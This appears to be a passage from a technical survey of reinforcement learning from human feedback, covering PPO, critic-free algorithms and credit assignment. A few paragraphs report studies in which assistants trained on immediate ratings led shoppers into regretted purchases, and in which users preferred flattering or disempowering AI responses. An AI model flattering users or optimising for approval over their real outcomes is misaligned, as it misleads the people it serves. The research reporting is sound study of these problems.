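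Constants also cause less trouble when each response gets a single score. Adding a constant to every response's score is harmless because each episode receives it exactly once. Adding a constant for every token would matter, since 0.01 per token adds 1 point to a response of 100 tokens and 5 points to one of 500. But because complete responses differ in length, a per-token constant would also change the predicted choices, so training could detect and correct it. Training could not do this with clips of equal length, because the constant would add the same amount to both clips.

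These simplifications no longer hold when people judge unfinished text. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that a person who reads half a solution to a maths problem judges it by how it will probably continue. Many automatic labels for reasoning steps work this way too. A program completes the solution several times from a given step and labels the step with the share of correct answers. If three out of four attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. It estimates the value of the text so far, not the reward for the latest step. Kim and colleagues support their claim about people with general findings from psychology, not with a test of how people judge reasoning steps.

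### When the response is not the end

In a conversation, the user's reply depends on what the model wrote. InstructGPT and similar systems were nevertheless trained to maximise the score of each response by itself. Knox and colleagues object that this amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns, even if the discount factor between the tokens of one response is 1. Rewards in a task with many decisions are supposed to add up, and the developers gave no reason for ignoring the later ones. Under the partial-return account, the comparisons cannot show what the discount factor between turns should be, because a clip with only one response contains no later reward to discount.

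Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state. A guess is right half the time, and a user who gets the wrong answer leaves. A clarifying question leads to the right answer on the next turn. With 1 point for a satisfied user, guessing has an expected immediate reward of 0.5 and asking has an immediate reward of 0. The model should therefore guess if the discount factor between turns is 0, but ask if it is 1, because asking then earns 1 point in total.

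Knox and colleagues also offer an answer to their own objection. If labellers judge the long-run merit of each response, they will prefer the question, and the reward model will learn optimal advantages of 0 for the question and −0.5 for the guess. Maximising the score of each response separately then produces the right behaviour, because the labellers have already taken the later turns into account. Developers can keep the same training code and need only interpret the score differently.

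The argument is valid, but it requires the labeller to know what a response will lead to many turns later. This is the hardest part of the problem, and in the Atari experiments the algorithm handled it. An optimal advantage also assumes that the model will respond as well as possible from then on, but a clarifying question is worth little if the model then misuses the answer. Kim and colleagues try to account for this by measuring regret with the policy that produced the text.

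### Can labellers see that far ahead?

Labellers with mistaken beliefs can teach the wrong goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real map and takes this choice as a correct judgement of advantage will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

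Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling choices with the bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the labeller's estimate of what will follow. Their method learns the two parts separately, so it can keep the person's goal and discard the mistaken belief. On a grid of 25 squares, it recovered the same goal from two simulated people with different beliefs, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately. The separation would not work with comparisons of single responses, because every response leads to its own new state and the labels cannot be used to determine how much of its score is reward and how much is expectation.

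Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested people's foresight more directly. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model provided the ratings for training. Then 200 people shopped with one of the two assistants, rated it, learned whether the product met their needs and rated it again:

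| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so these ratings contained almost no information about which assistant would serve them better. The test was difficult because only the assistant could see the products' features, and people couldn't check its claims. Labellers who can look things up should do better, but many real users are in the same position as these shoppers.

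Ratings from real conversations suggest the same thing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them more positively than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that a user's judgements or actions had actually been distorted, and users often expressed regret in these conversations. The data do not show how the same users would have rated a better response. In an experiment with 500 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that 54.6% chose a flattering AI system over a neutral and a challenging one for further conversation. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

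Labellers who can see the next turn do not have to predict it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, simulated users who answered a model's clarifying question, and labelled the question by whether the model's next response gave the user the right answer. They compared these labels with labels from an existing reward model trained on judgements of single turns. The new labels raised the accuracy of three language models' final answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 28.3 to 32.8, from 30.9 to 36.5 and from 29.5 to 33.9. Some of the gain may have come from using labels made for this task, since the existing reward model was a general one.

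## Why was PPO used, and which of its parts are needed?

An algorithm has to turn a reward model's scores into changes in the policy's probabilities. OpenAI used PPO for this in its early language models. Researchers had designed PPO for control tasks, and it has parts that a bandit problem may not need: a critic, a separate advantage for each token, and a limit on how far each update can move the policy. Later algorithms leave out some of these parts. In experiments with short responses, the critic added little. On reasoning thousands of tokens long, a standard critic made training collapse, but using a better-trained one gave better results than algorithms without a critic.

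### From TRPO to PPO

In a control task, the agent's behaviour determines its training data. If an update is too large, a robot that could walk may fall over immediately, and the next batch of experience then consists mostly of falls. The policy gradient gives the direction of a helpful small change but does not determine how large a step is safe.

TRPO, the algorithm behind the simulated robots of 2017, limits how far each update can move the policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) explains why. TRPO rates a new policy by the advantages of its actions, but it measures these advantages under the old policy and in the states the old policy visited. The new policy would visit other states, so the rating is reliable only while the two policies are similar. TRPO therefore looks for the policy with the best rating among those whose KL divergence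 from the old policy stays below a limit.

PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, replaces this constraint with a simpler rule. Let $w_t$ be an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function moves any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ to the nearest end of that range. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

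Suppose the old policy chose an action with a probability of 50%. If the action has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the new probability reaches 60%, and the action no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability falls to 40%. The limit is one-sided because the formula takes a minimum, so if training has lowered the probability of an action with a positive advantage to 30%, PPO still raises it.

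Clipping has no effect on the first update with a batch, because every ratio is still 1.

PPO was already familiar at OpenAI when Ziegler and colleagues applied reward learning to language models in 2019. One of those colleagues, Alec Radford, had co-written the PPO paper.

### One update on a language model

With a language model, one round of PPO has six steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the system stores the probability of every chosen token.
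2. The reward model scores each finished response.
3. The system compares each token's probability with the reference model's and subtracts a KL charge from that token's reward. The last token also receives the score.
4. The critic estimates the value of the text before each token. The system combines these values with the rewards to get an advantage for each token.
5. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on PPO's clipped objective.
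6. The critic also takes gradient steps, which reduce the squared difference between its values and the returns that followed.

The updated policy then generates new responses for the next round. Ahmadian and colleagues note that the system may have to hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for the critic and its training data structures at 112 gigabytes for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

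Step 4 usually relies on generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed in 2015 for simulated robots:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, which is positive if the reward plus the critic's new estimate is higher than its previous estimate. The parameter λ determines how heavily later surprises count towards an earlier token's advantage. With λ = 0, only the immediate surprise counts. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$.

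### Four tokens

Suppose a response has four tokens and a final score of 1, with a discount factor of 1. The table lists the critic's values and the KL penalties. A negative penalty means the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL charge | 0.02 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reward | −0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
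| Return from here on | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Critic's value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

For the third token, the calculation is 0.96 − 0.4 = 0.56 with λ = 1, and 0.01 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.51 with λ = 0.

The second token has an advantage of 0.36 with λ = 1 but −0.20 with λ = 0. Its KL penalty is zero and the response scored well, so the negative value comes only from the critic, whose estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after this token. If the critic is right, the token was a mistake that the third token repaired, and PPO should make it less likely; otherwise, PPO makes a harmless token less likely. With λ = 1, an error in the critic's estimate after the second token would not affect that token's advantage.

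### Algorithms without a critic

Several algorithms avoid this problem by having no critic. They give every token of response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

They differ in how they calculate it. REINFORCE with a baseline subtracts a number $b$ from the response's total reward $R_i$. This number is often the average of all rewards so far in training:

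$$A_i = R_i - b$$

For RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the baseline is the average reward of the other $k-1$ responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, subtracts the mean reward $\mu$ of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The response in the example has a total reward of 0.94. If the other responses to the prompt average 0.5, RLOO gives each of the four tokens an advantage of 0.44.

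Dividing by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of eight responses are correct, GRPO gives them an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38. With RLOO, a correct response gets 0.57 in the first case and 1 in the second. If all eight responses earn the same reward, both algorithms give them an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to learning.

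Kazemnejad and colleagues object that GRPO biases the update by including the response's own reward in the mean. Han and Hu show that, without the division by $\sigma$, GRPO's update is just RLOO's multiplied by $(k-1)/k$, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

GRPO is close to PPO without the critic, since it keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping. The basic forms of REINFORCE and RLOO have no critic, ratios or clipping.

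### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether PPO's extra parts help with ordinary responses. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to reply helpfully and harmlessly in conversations, and they repeated the conversation task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. On each task, all the algorithms that needed a reward model used the same one.

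They first varied λ, testing values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. On the conversation task with Llama, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, so the reduction in noise was not worth the bias from the critic. They attribute this to the pretrained policy's narrow range of likely tokens. After the first token, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely next token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. The responses, and therefore the updates, should vary much less than with a randomly initialised policy.

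Clipping made almost no difference. It was active less than 5% of the time on average, and training without it went slightly better, if anything. The researchers took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had few updates in which to move away from the one that generated the responses.

They then compared complete algorithms. GPT-4 judged each model's outputs against the dataset's reference summaries or, for conversations, against the replies that people had preferred. The win rates were:

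| | Summaries, Pythia | Conversations, Pythia | Conversations, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Token-level policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE used only an average of past rewards as its baseline, ignoring the prompt, yet it did at least as well as the token-level policy gradient with a learned critic. The critic thus brought no visible benefit. RLOO improved on REINFORCE by comparing responses to the same prompt, so an easy prompt no longer made a mediocre response look good. But at $k = 4$ it also generated twice as many responses per training step as at $k = 2$, so the top row for summaries reflects extra data as well as a better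 algorithm.

### Was the PPO baseline weak?

The largest gap in the table is on the conversation task with Llama, where PPO scored 20 points below the unclipped policy gradient. PPO's replies on this task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the unclipped policy gradient, about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model said only that it can cause muscle soreness or injury. The RLOO models gave the same explanation and added advice on how to stretch. GPT-4 had to pick the more helpful reply, which put such short answers at a disadvantage. On summaries, where brevity is an advantage, PPO was only three points behind the unclipped version.

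PPO is also sensitive to its settings, and Ahmadian and colleagues chose its learning rate from just two values. RLOO's came from three.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how much tuning can matter. They began with a basic version of PPO, with batches of 64, and added three changes one after another. They normalised the advantages across each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, used larger batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The conversation model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming model was Code Llama with 34 billion. The programming columns show the share of problems that at least one of five attempts solved:

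| | Conversation reward | Introductory programming | Competition programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO halved the supervised model's success rate on programming, while the tuned version more than doubled it on competition problems. Even basic PPO brought most of the gain on conversations.

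GPT-4 preferred the replies of Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO model 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. Ahmadian and colleagues used the same family of conversation data and found DPO 30 points ahead of PPO with Llama. The models and judging procedures differed, but a reversal this large suggests that Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO could have done much better. Xu and colleagues showed that PPO can work well, but they did not test REINFORCE or RLOO, so their results don't show whether PPO needs its critic.

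The evidence about λ is stronger than the evidence for the size of PPO's deficit. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched much more widely for good PPO settings on maths problems with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and they also found that λ = 1 worked best. For responses of ordinary length, the best-supported conclusion is that PPO should not replace the actual score with the critic's estimates. Whether a critic is useful only as a baseline depends on the resources it needs compared with sampling more responses.

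### What thousands of tokens change

Most PPO implementations set λ to 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces this value to Atari and simulated robots, where rewards accumulate along the way and returns are noisy. When the only substantial reward comes at the end, the final surprise is weighted by $\lambda^n$ for a token $n$ steps earlier. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 60% for a token 10 steps from the end and 9% for one 48 steps from the end, the length of a Reddit summary. At 500 steps, it is less than a hundred-billionth.

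Unlike a discount factor, λ does not change the goal of training. The critic's estimates replace the signal that λ removes, so nothing would be lost if the critic were exact. But the training signal for early tokens in a long response then depends almost entirely on the critic.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence precise. Its bound on PPO's errors includes a coefficient for the critic's effect on the policy. Without discounting, this coefficient simplifies to $1-\lambda^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the number of actions. It is zero if λ = 1 or if the whole response counts as one action. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.91 for 49 tokens and almost 1 for 500. The theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true values, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

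Yuan and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, on competition maths. The model had already learned to write out long reasoning before its answer. Soon after PPO training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues identified two causes. One is that PPO implementations often initialise the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. The copy's estimates therefore rise as a response goes on, however good or bad the reasoning, and each token seems to be an improvement. If the estimates rise by 0.001 per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives a token near the end an undeserved advantage of about 0.001 and an early token almost 0.02. They conclude that this favours early tokens and so shortens the responses. The same mechanism would fit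 the 16.5-token replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments.

The other cause is how the critic is trained. With λ = 0.95, its targets come mostly from its own later estimates. The final result barely affects the targets early in a long response, so the critic cannot correct its mistakes there.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they froze it and trained the critic to predict the final results of its responses. Then, during policy training, they set λ to 1 for the critic but kept a lower value for the policy. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the models solved the following shares at the first attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

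| | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO with λ = 1 for both critic and policy | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO with λ = 0.95 for the policy | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO with λ = 0.99 for the policy | 41.9% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On general science questions and programming, the two were within a percentage point of each other. Most of the training problems were mathematical.

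Here λ = 1 was clearly worse for the policy, unlike on short responses, probably because the update adds up noise from thousands of tokens and a good critic has more noise to remove. But errors in the repaired critic can still bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues argue that a separate λ for the critic adds no such bias. This is true of the value that PPO subtracts as a baseline, but not of the critic's estimates that PPO uses in place of the final result.

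The same group at ByteDance extended the method a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, let the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token response, the final result keeps 37% of its weight 500 tokens from the end, but still almost none at the start. The early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which is why its training matters so much.

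On AIME 2024, plain PPO scored 5, a critic-free method called DAPO scored 50, and VAPO scored 60. Three repeated runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61. VAPO scored 11 without the critic's initial training, 33 without the separate λ for the critic, and 45 with a fixed λ for the policy.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes only partly from its critic. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, and it scored 54 without this, so the critic may contribute closer to four points than ten. The main evidence for repaired critics is also limited to one company, one base model and a competition with 30 problems a year.

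### Why critics fail at reasoning

Sampling can also produce good values, without better initialisation. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with estimates from nine completions sampled from each reasoning step. The same kind of sampling also produces automatic labels for reasoning steps. The rest of VinePPO is ordinary PPO.

This also allowed the researchers to check PPO's critic. They used 256 continuations from each step to closely approximate its true value. The critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, a standard measure of how well a critic is trained. But when it had to pick the highest-value step from five sampled next steps, its choices were close to random for most of training. The critic may have predicted returns well by telling easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it choose between two steps in the same solution.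 Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because later text differs more from anything in its training data.

VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of maths problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. On the harder set, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one, even though its updates were slower. Accurate values for individual steps can therefore help. The solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and sampling nine continuations per step would take far more computation on very long solutions.

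### One value for the whole response

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, took the opposite approach and gave the critic an easier task. SPPO (sequence-level PPO) treats the response as one action in a contextual bandit problem. Its critic sees only the prompt and predicts the chance that the policy will solve it. Every token then gets the advantage

$$A = R - V(x).$$

In SPPO, if the critic predicts an 80% chance of success, every token of a correct response gets an advantage of 0.2 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.8. SPPO therefore needs only one response per prompt, while RLOO and GRPO need several. It still applies PPO's clipping to each token.

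The researchers trained two reasoning models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These are the average scores on five maths tests:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| RLOO | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.6 |

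The differences between SPPO, GRPO and RLOO are small, and SPPO's clearer advantage is speed. Wang and colleagues report that it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast. A critic much smaller than the policy worked well enough, probably because predicting whether a problem is solvable is easier than solving it.

PPO's λ was 1 here, so decay of the final signal cannot explain its poor results. Wang and colleagues found that its critic could distinguish correct from incorrect responses only near the end. If the critic cannot distinguish them earlier, the advantages depend more on a token's position than on its contribution. An advantage close to zero is still reasonable at the end of a correct solution, because the result is settled by then. Training the token-level critic with SPPO's loss function did not help.

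The comparison shows that a single value estimate per prompt works better than poor per-token estimates. It did not include VC-PPO or VAPO, so it does not show whether a single estimate also works better than good per-token estimates.

### Clipping when the data are old

The finding that clipping hardly matters applies to policies that train on their own recent responses. In the typical 2026 system that Han and Hu describe, however, the copy of the policy that generates the responses is often a few updates behind the copy being trained. There is also a small mismatch between the generating and training software. Developers correct for both with probability ratios that they clip or cap.

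A baseline normally only reduces noise, but with capped ratios it also changes the average update. Suppose the older policy chose A and B equally often, the current one chooses A 80% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The exact ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the updates cancel on average, as they should when neither choice is better. If the system caps ratios at 1.2, A counts for less, and the average update moves the policy back towards B. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the rewards prevents this.

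GSPO, from Zheng and colleagues, clips whole responses based on the ratio

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens. The exponent makes responses of different lengths comparable: if every token becomes 0.01% more likely, $s_i$ is 1.0001 at any length.

GSPO also multiplies each response's update by $s_i$. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether this is necessary by removing the multiplication and keeping the clipping. The learning curves with and without the multiplication mostly overlapped for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on maths problems. This is unsurprising, because $s_i$ is normally so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little. The paper hypothesises that GSPO works because it excludes responses whose probabilities have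 shifted too far.

GSPO's update, as *HISPO* writes it, also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. *VAPO* instead gives all tokens in a batch equal weight, which raised its AIME score from 53 to 60. VAPO is a different algorithm, so GSPO might not benefit in the same way.

### Algorithms in use in 2026

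Training methods published in 2026 include both critic-free algorithms and new kinds of critic. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn a series of tasks, uses GSPO at every stage on the grounds that GRPO's per-token ratios are noisy and can make training unstable over long episodes. One study cannot show how common this choice is, and Su and colleagues (October 2026) describe PPO as widely used but still difficult to tune.

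## Does one score per response make learning harder?

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all have to turn one score into changes to hundreds of token probabilities. Rewards this sparse usually slow reinforcement learning, yet InstructGPT improved a great deal in only 256,000 episodes. "Harder" can refer to four problems here, and moving to text affected each differently.

| Problem | Atari and simulated robots | Language models |
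|---|---|---|
| Exploring | The agent starts with random actions and may never reach a reward | The model already writes plausible responses |
| Learning the dynamics | The algorithm does not know what an action will lead to | Each token simply joins the text |
| Assigning credit | A predicted reward at every step, but with delayed effects | One score for the whole response |
| Human labels | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task | 5,000 choices for a writing style, about 65,000 comparisons for summaries |

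### Exploring from a pretrained start

A policy can only learn from good behaviour that it sometimes produces. Suppose a question has one correct answer of ten tokens, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A policy that picked tokens at random would produce the answer about once in 10^45 attempts, while a pretrained model might produce it once in a hundred.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this head start with a coverage coefficient:

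$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here ρ is the starting model and π\* is the best policy under the KL penalty. In the Bergen example, the starting model gives "Yes, often" a probability of 10%. The best policy gives it 34% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 0.25, so the coefficients for this response are 3.4 and 9.5. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses the starting model must write before it produces a very good one by chance.

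They prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm must sample at least about this many responses. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce how many of those responses need a score, but the model still has to generate them. PPO instead samples from its current policy and relies on chance to produce a good response, so it may need a score for every attempt. The analysis covers a simplified family of models in which training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features.

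Exploration therefore remains hard on problems the pretrained model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight responses, all eight will fail more than 99.9% of the time. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, much as an untrained agent had nothing to learn from in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Known dynamics and free restarts

*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* shows how much it can help an agent that sees only the total loss of each episode to know the dynamics, or what its actions do. With $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, the agent's accumulated loss relative to the best policy grows as $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ if it knows the dynamics. If it does not, the paper's guarantee is $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$, larger by a factor of $H\sqrt{S}$. For 20 steps and 100 states, that factor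 is 200. These formulas depend on the number of states, so they are of little use for text, where every possible beginning is a separate state.

Because responses are text, a system can also return to any unfinished response and continue it differently. *VinePPO* did this to estimate the value of each reasoning step. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation, which selects a few tokens in a finished response and generates two new continuations from each. If most continuations that start before a sentence succeed and most that start after it fail, the sentence was probably a mistake.

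Restarts can make exploration easier too. Suppose a good response depends on 20 particular tokens, and the starting model gives each of them a probability of one half. The model gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. A system that could test each token separately would need only a few attempts per token. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm with restarts can rely on the starting model's coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, provided that the values of unfinished text have a simple linear form.

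### How the noise grows with length

A good initial policy and known dynamics don't show which tokens determined the score. To see how this affects learning, suppose a response consists of $T$ choices between two equally likely words, and only the first choice matters. The score $R$ is 1 if that choice is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of choice $t$. If each choice has its own parameter, $g_t$ is ½ for one word and −½ for the other. The update for each choice is $R\,g_t$:

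- For the first choice, it is always ½, because $R$ and $g_1$ change sign together. This is the signal.
- For every other choice, it is ½ or −½ with equal probability. Its average is 0 and its variance is ¼. This is noise.

Averaging over $n$ responses reduces the total noise variance to $(T-1)/(4n)$, while the squared signal stays at ¼. The two are equal when $n = T-1$, which means 9 responses if each has 10 choices and 499 if each has 500.

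Real text is less noisy because most tokens are predictable. If a word has probability $p$, the variance of $g_t$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 at 99%. Five hundred choices at 99% produce about as much noise as 20 even ones. Pretraining therefore makes both credit assignment and exploration easier.

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives a more pessimistic estimate for tokens that share parameters, as they do in a real network:

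$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_t g_t\Big) = \sum_t \mathrm{Var}(R\,g_t) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(R\,g_i, R\,g_j)$$

There are $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so the noise could grow with the square of the length in the worst case. But this cannot happen if the current policy wrote the responses, the score stays between −1 and 1, and the size of each token's gradient is limited. Given the text so far, $g_t$ averages zero, so the products of different tokens' gradients also average zero:

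$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|R\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2$$

The right-hand side grows only in proportion to $T$. Faster growth must have another cause, such as responses from an outdated policy or scores that increase with response length.

### When step-by-step credit helps

Jang wrote the note to correct his claim on a podcast that treating each token as a separate action makes the update noisier than treating the whole response as one action. The two updates are identical when there is a single final reward and no baseline. When every token gets a reward, treating tokens as separate actions makes the update less noisy, because the update for each token can leave out earlier rewards, which that token could not have affected.

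In the example, suppose that every choice now matters and earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table gives the variance of the update from one response, divided by the squared signal:

| Rewards counted for each choice | 10 choices | 100 choices | 500 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, as one final score | 9 | 99 | 499 |
| Those from this choice onwards | 4.5 | 49.5 | 249.5 |
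| Only the choice's own reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example, leaving out earlier rewards halves the noise, and leaving out later ones as well removes the rest. Leaving out later rewards is correct here only because no choice affects the rewards that come after it, whereas in real text an early mistake can ruin the rest of the response.

Developers rarely get even the first of these gains, because they have no reliable reward for each token. Helpfulness and passing tests are properties of the complete response. Jang therefore sees the lack of token rewards as the obstacle, rather than the bandit view itself.

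### How many bits does a score carry?

One common argument compares how many bits of information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) restates it and asks why reinforcement learning works so well anyway. In pretraining, every token of text is a correct answer to learn from and can provide up to $\log_2 V$ bits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, or about 15 bits when $V$ is 32,000. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per response, even if the response has 100,000 tokens.

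The average is below one bit unless success and failure are equally likely. It is 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time.

*sft v rl* (2025) collects objections from several researchers. Susan Zhang notes that the limit comes from using only one binary reward per response, and that with a reward for each token, the information could grow with the response's length. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a rare success should change the model more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success provides about 20 bits of information, and a one-in-ten success about 3.3. But one-in-a-million successes happen so seldom that they add little to the average information per response.

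In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains. However many responses the policy writes, their scores add no information about people beyond what the earlier comparisons provided. A ranking of four responses has 24 possible orders and provides at most 4.6 bits, while a ranking of nine provides at most 18.5. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings thus contained at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits, which is the most that 10,000 to 40,000 tokens of ordinary text could contain.

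A small amount of information can be enough because the pretrained model already contains most of the behaviour. Choosing one of 1,000 ways of responding takes only about 10 bits, whereas learning to write English from human rankings would take far more.

### What a denser reward must preserve

Many researchers have tried to split the score into rewards for smaller pieces of text, but a careless split can change which response is best. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the condition for avoiding this is that an action leading to a worse final outcome must always score lower than the best action once all later step rewards are counted.

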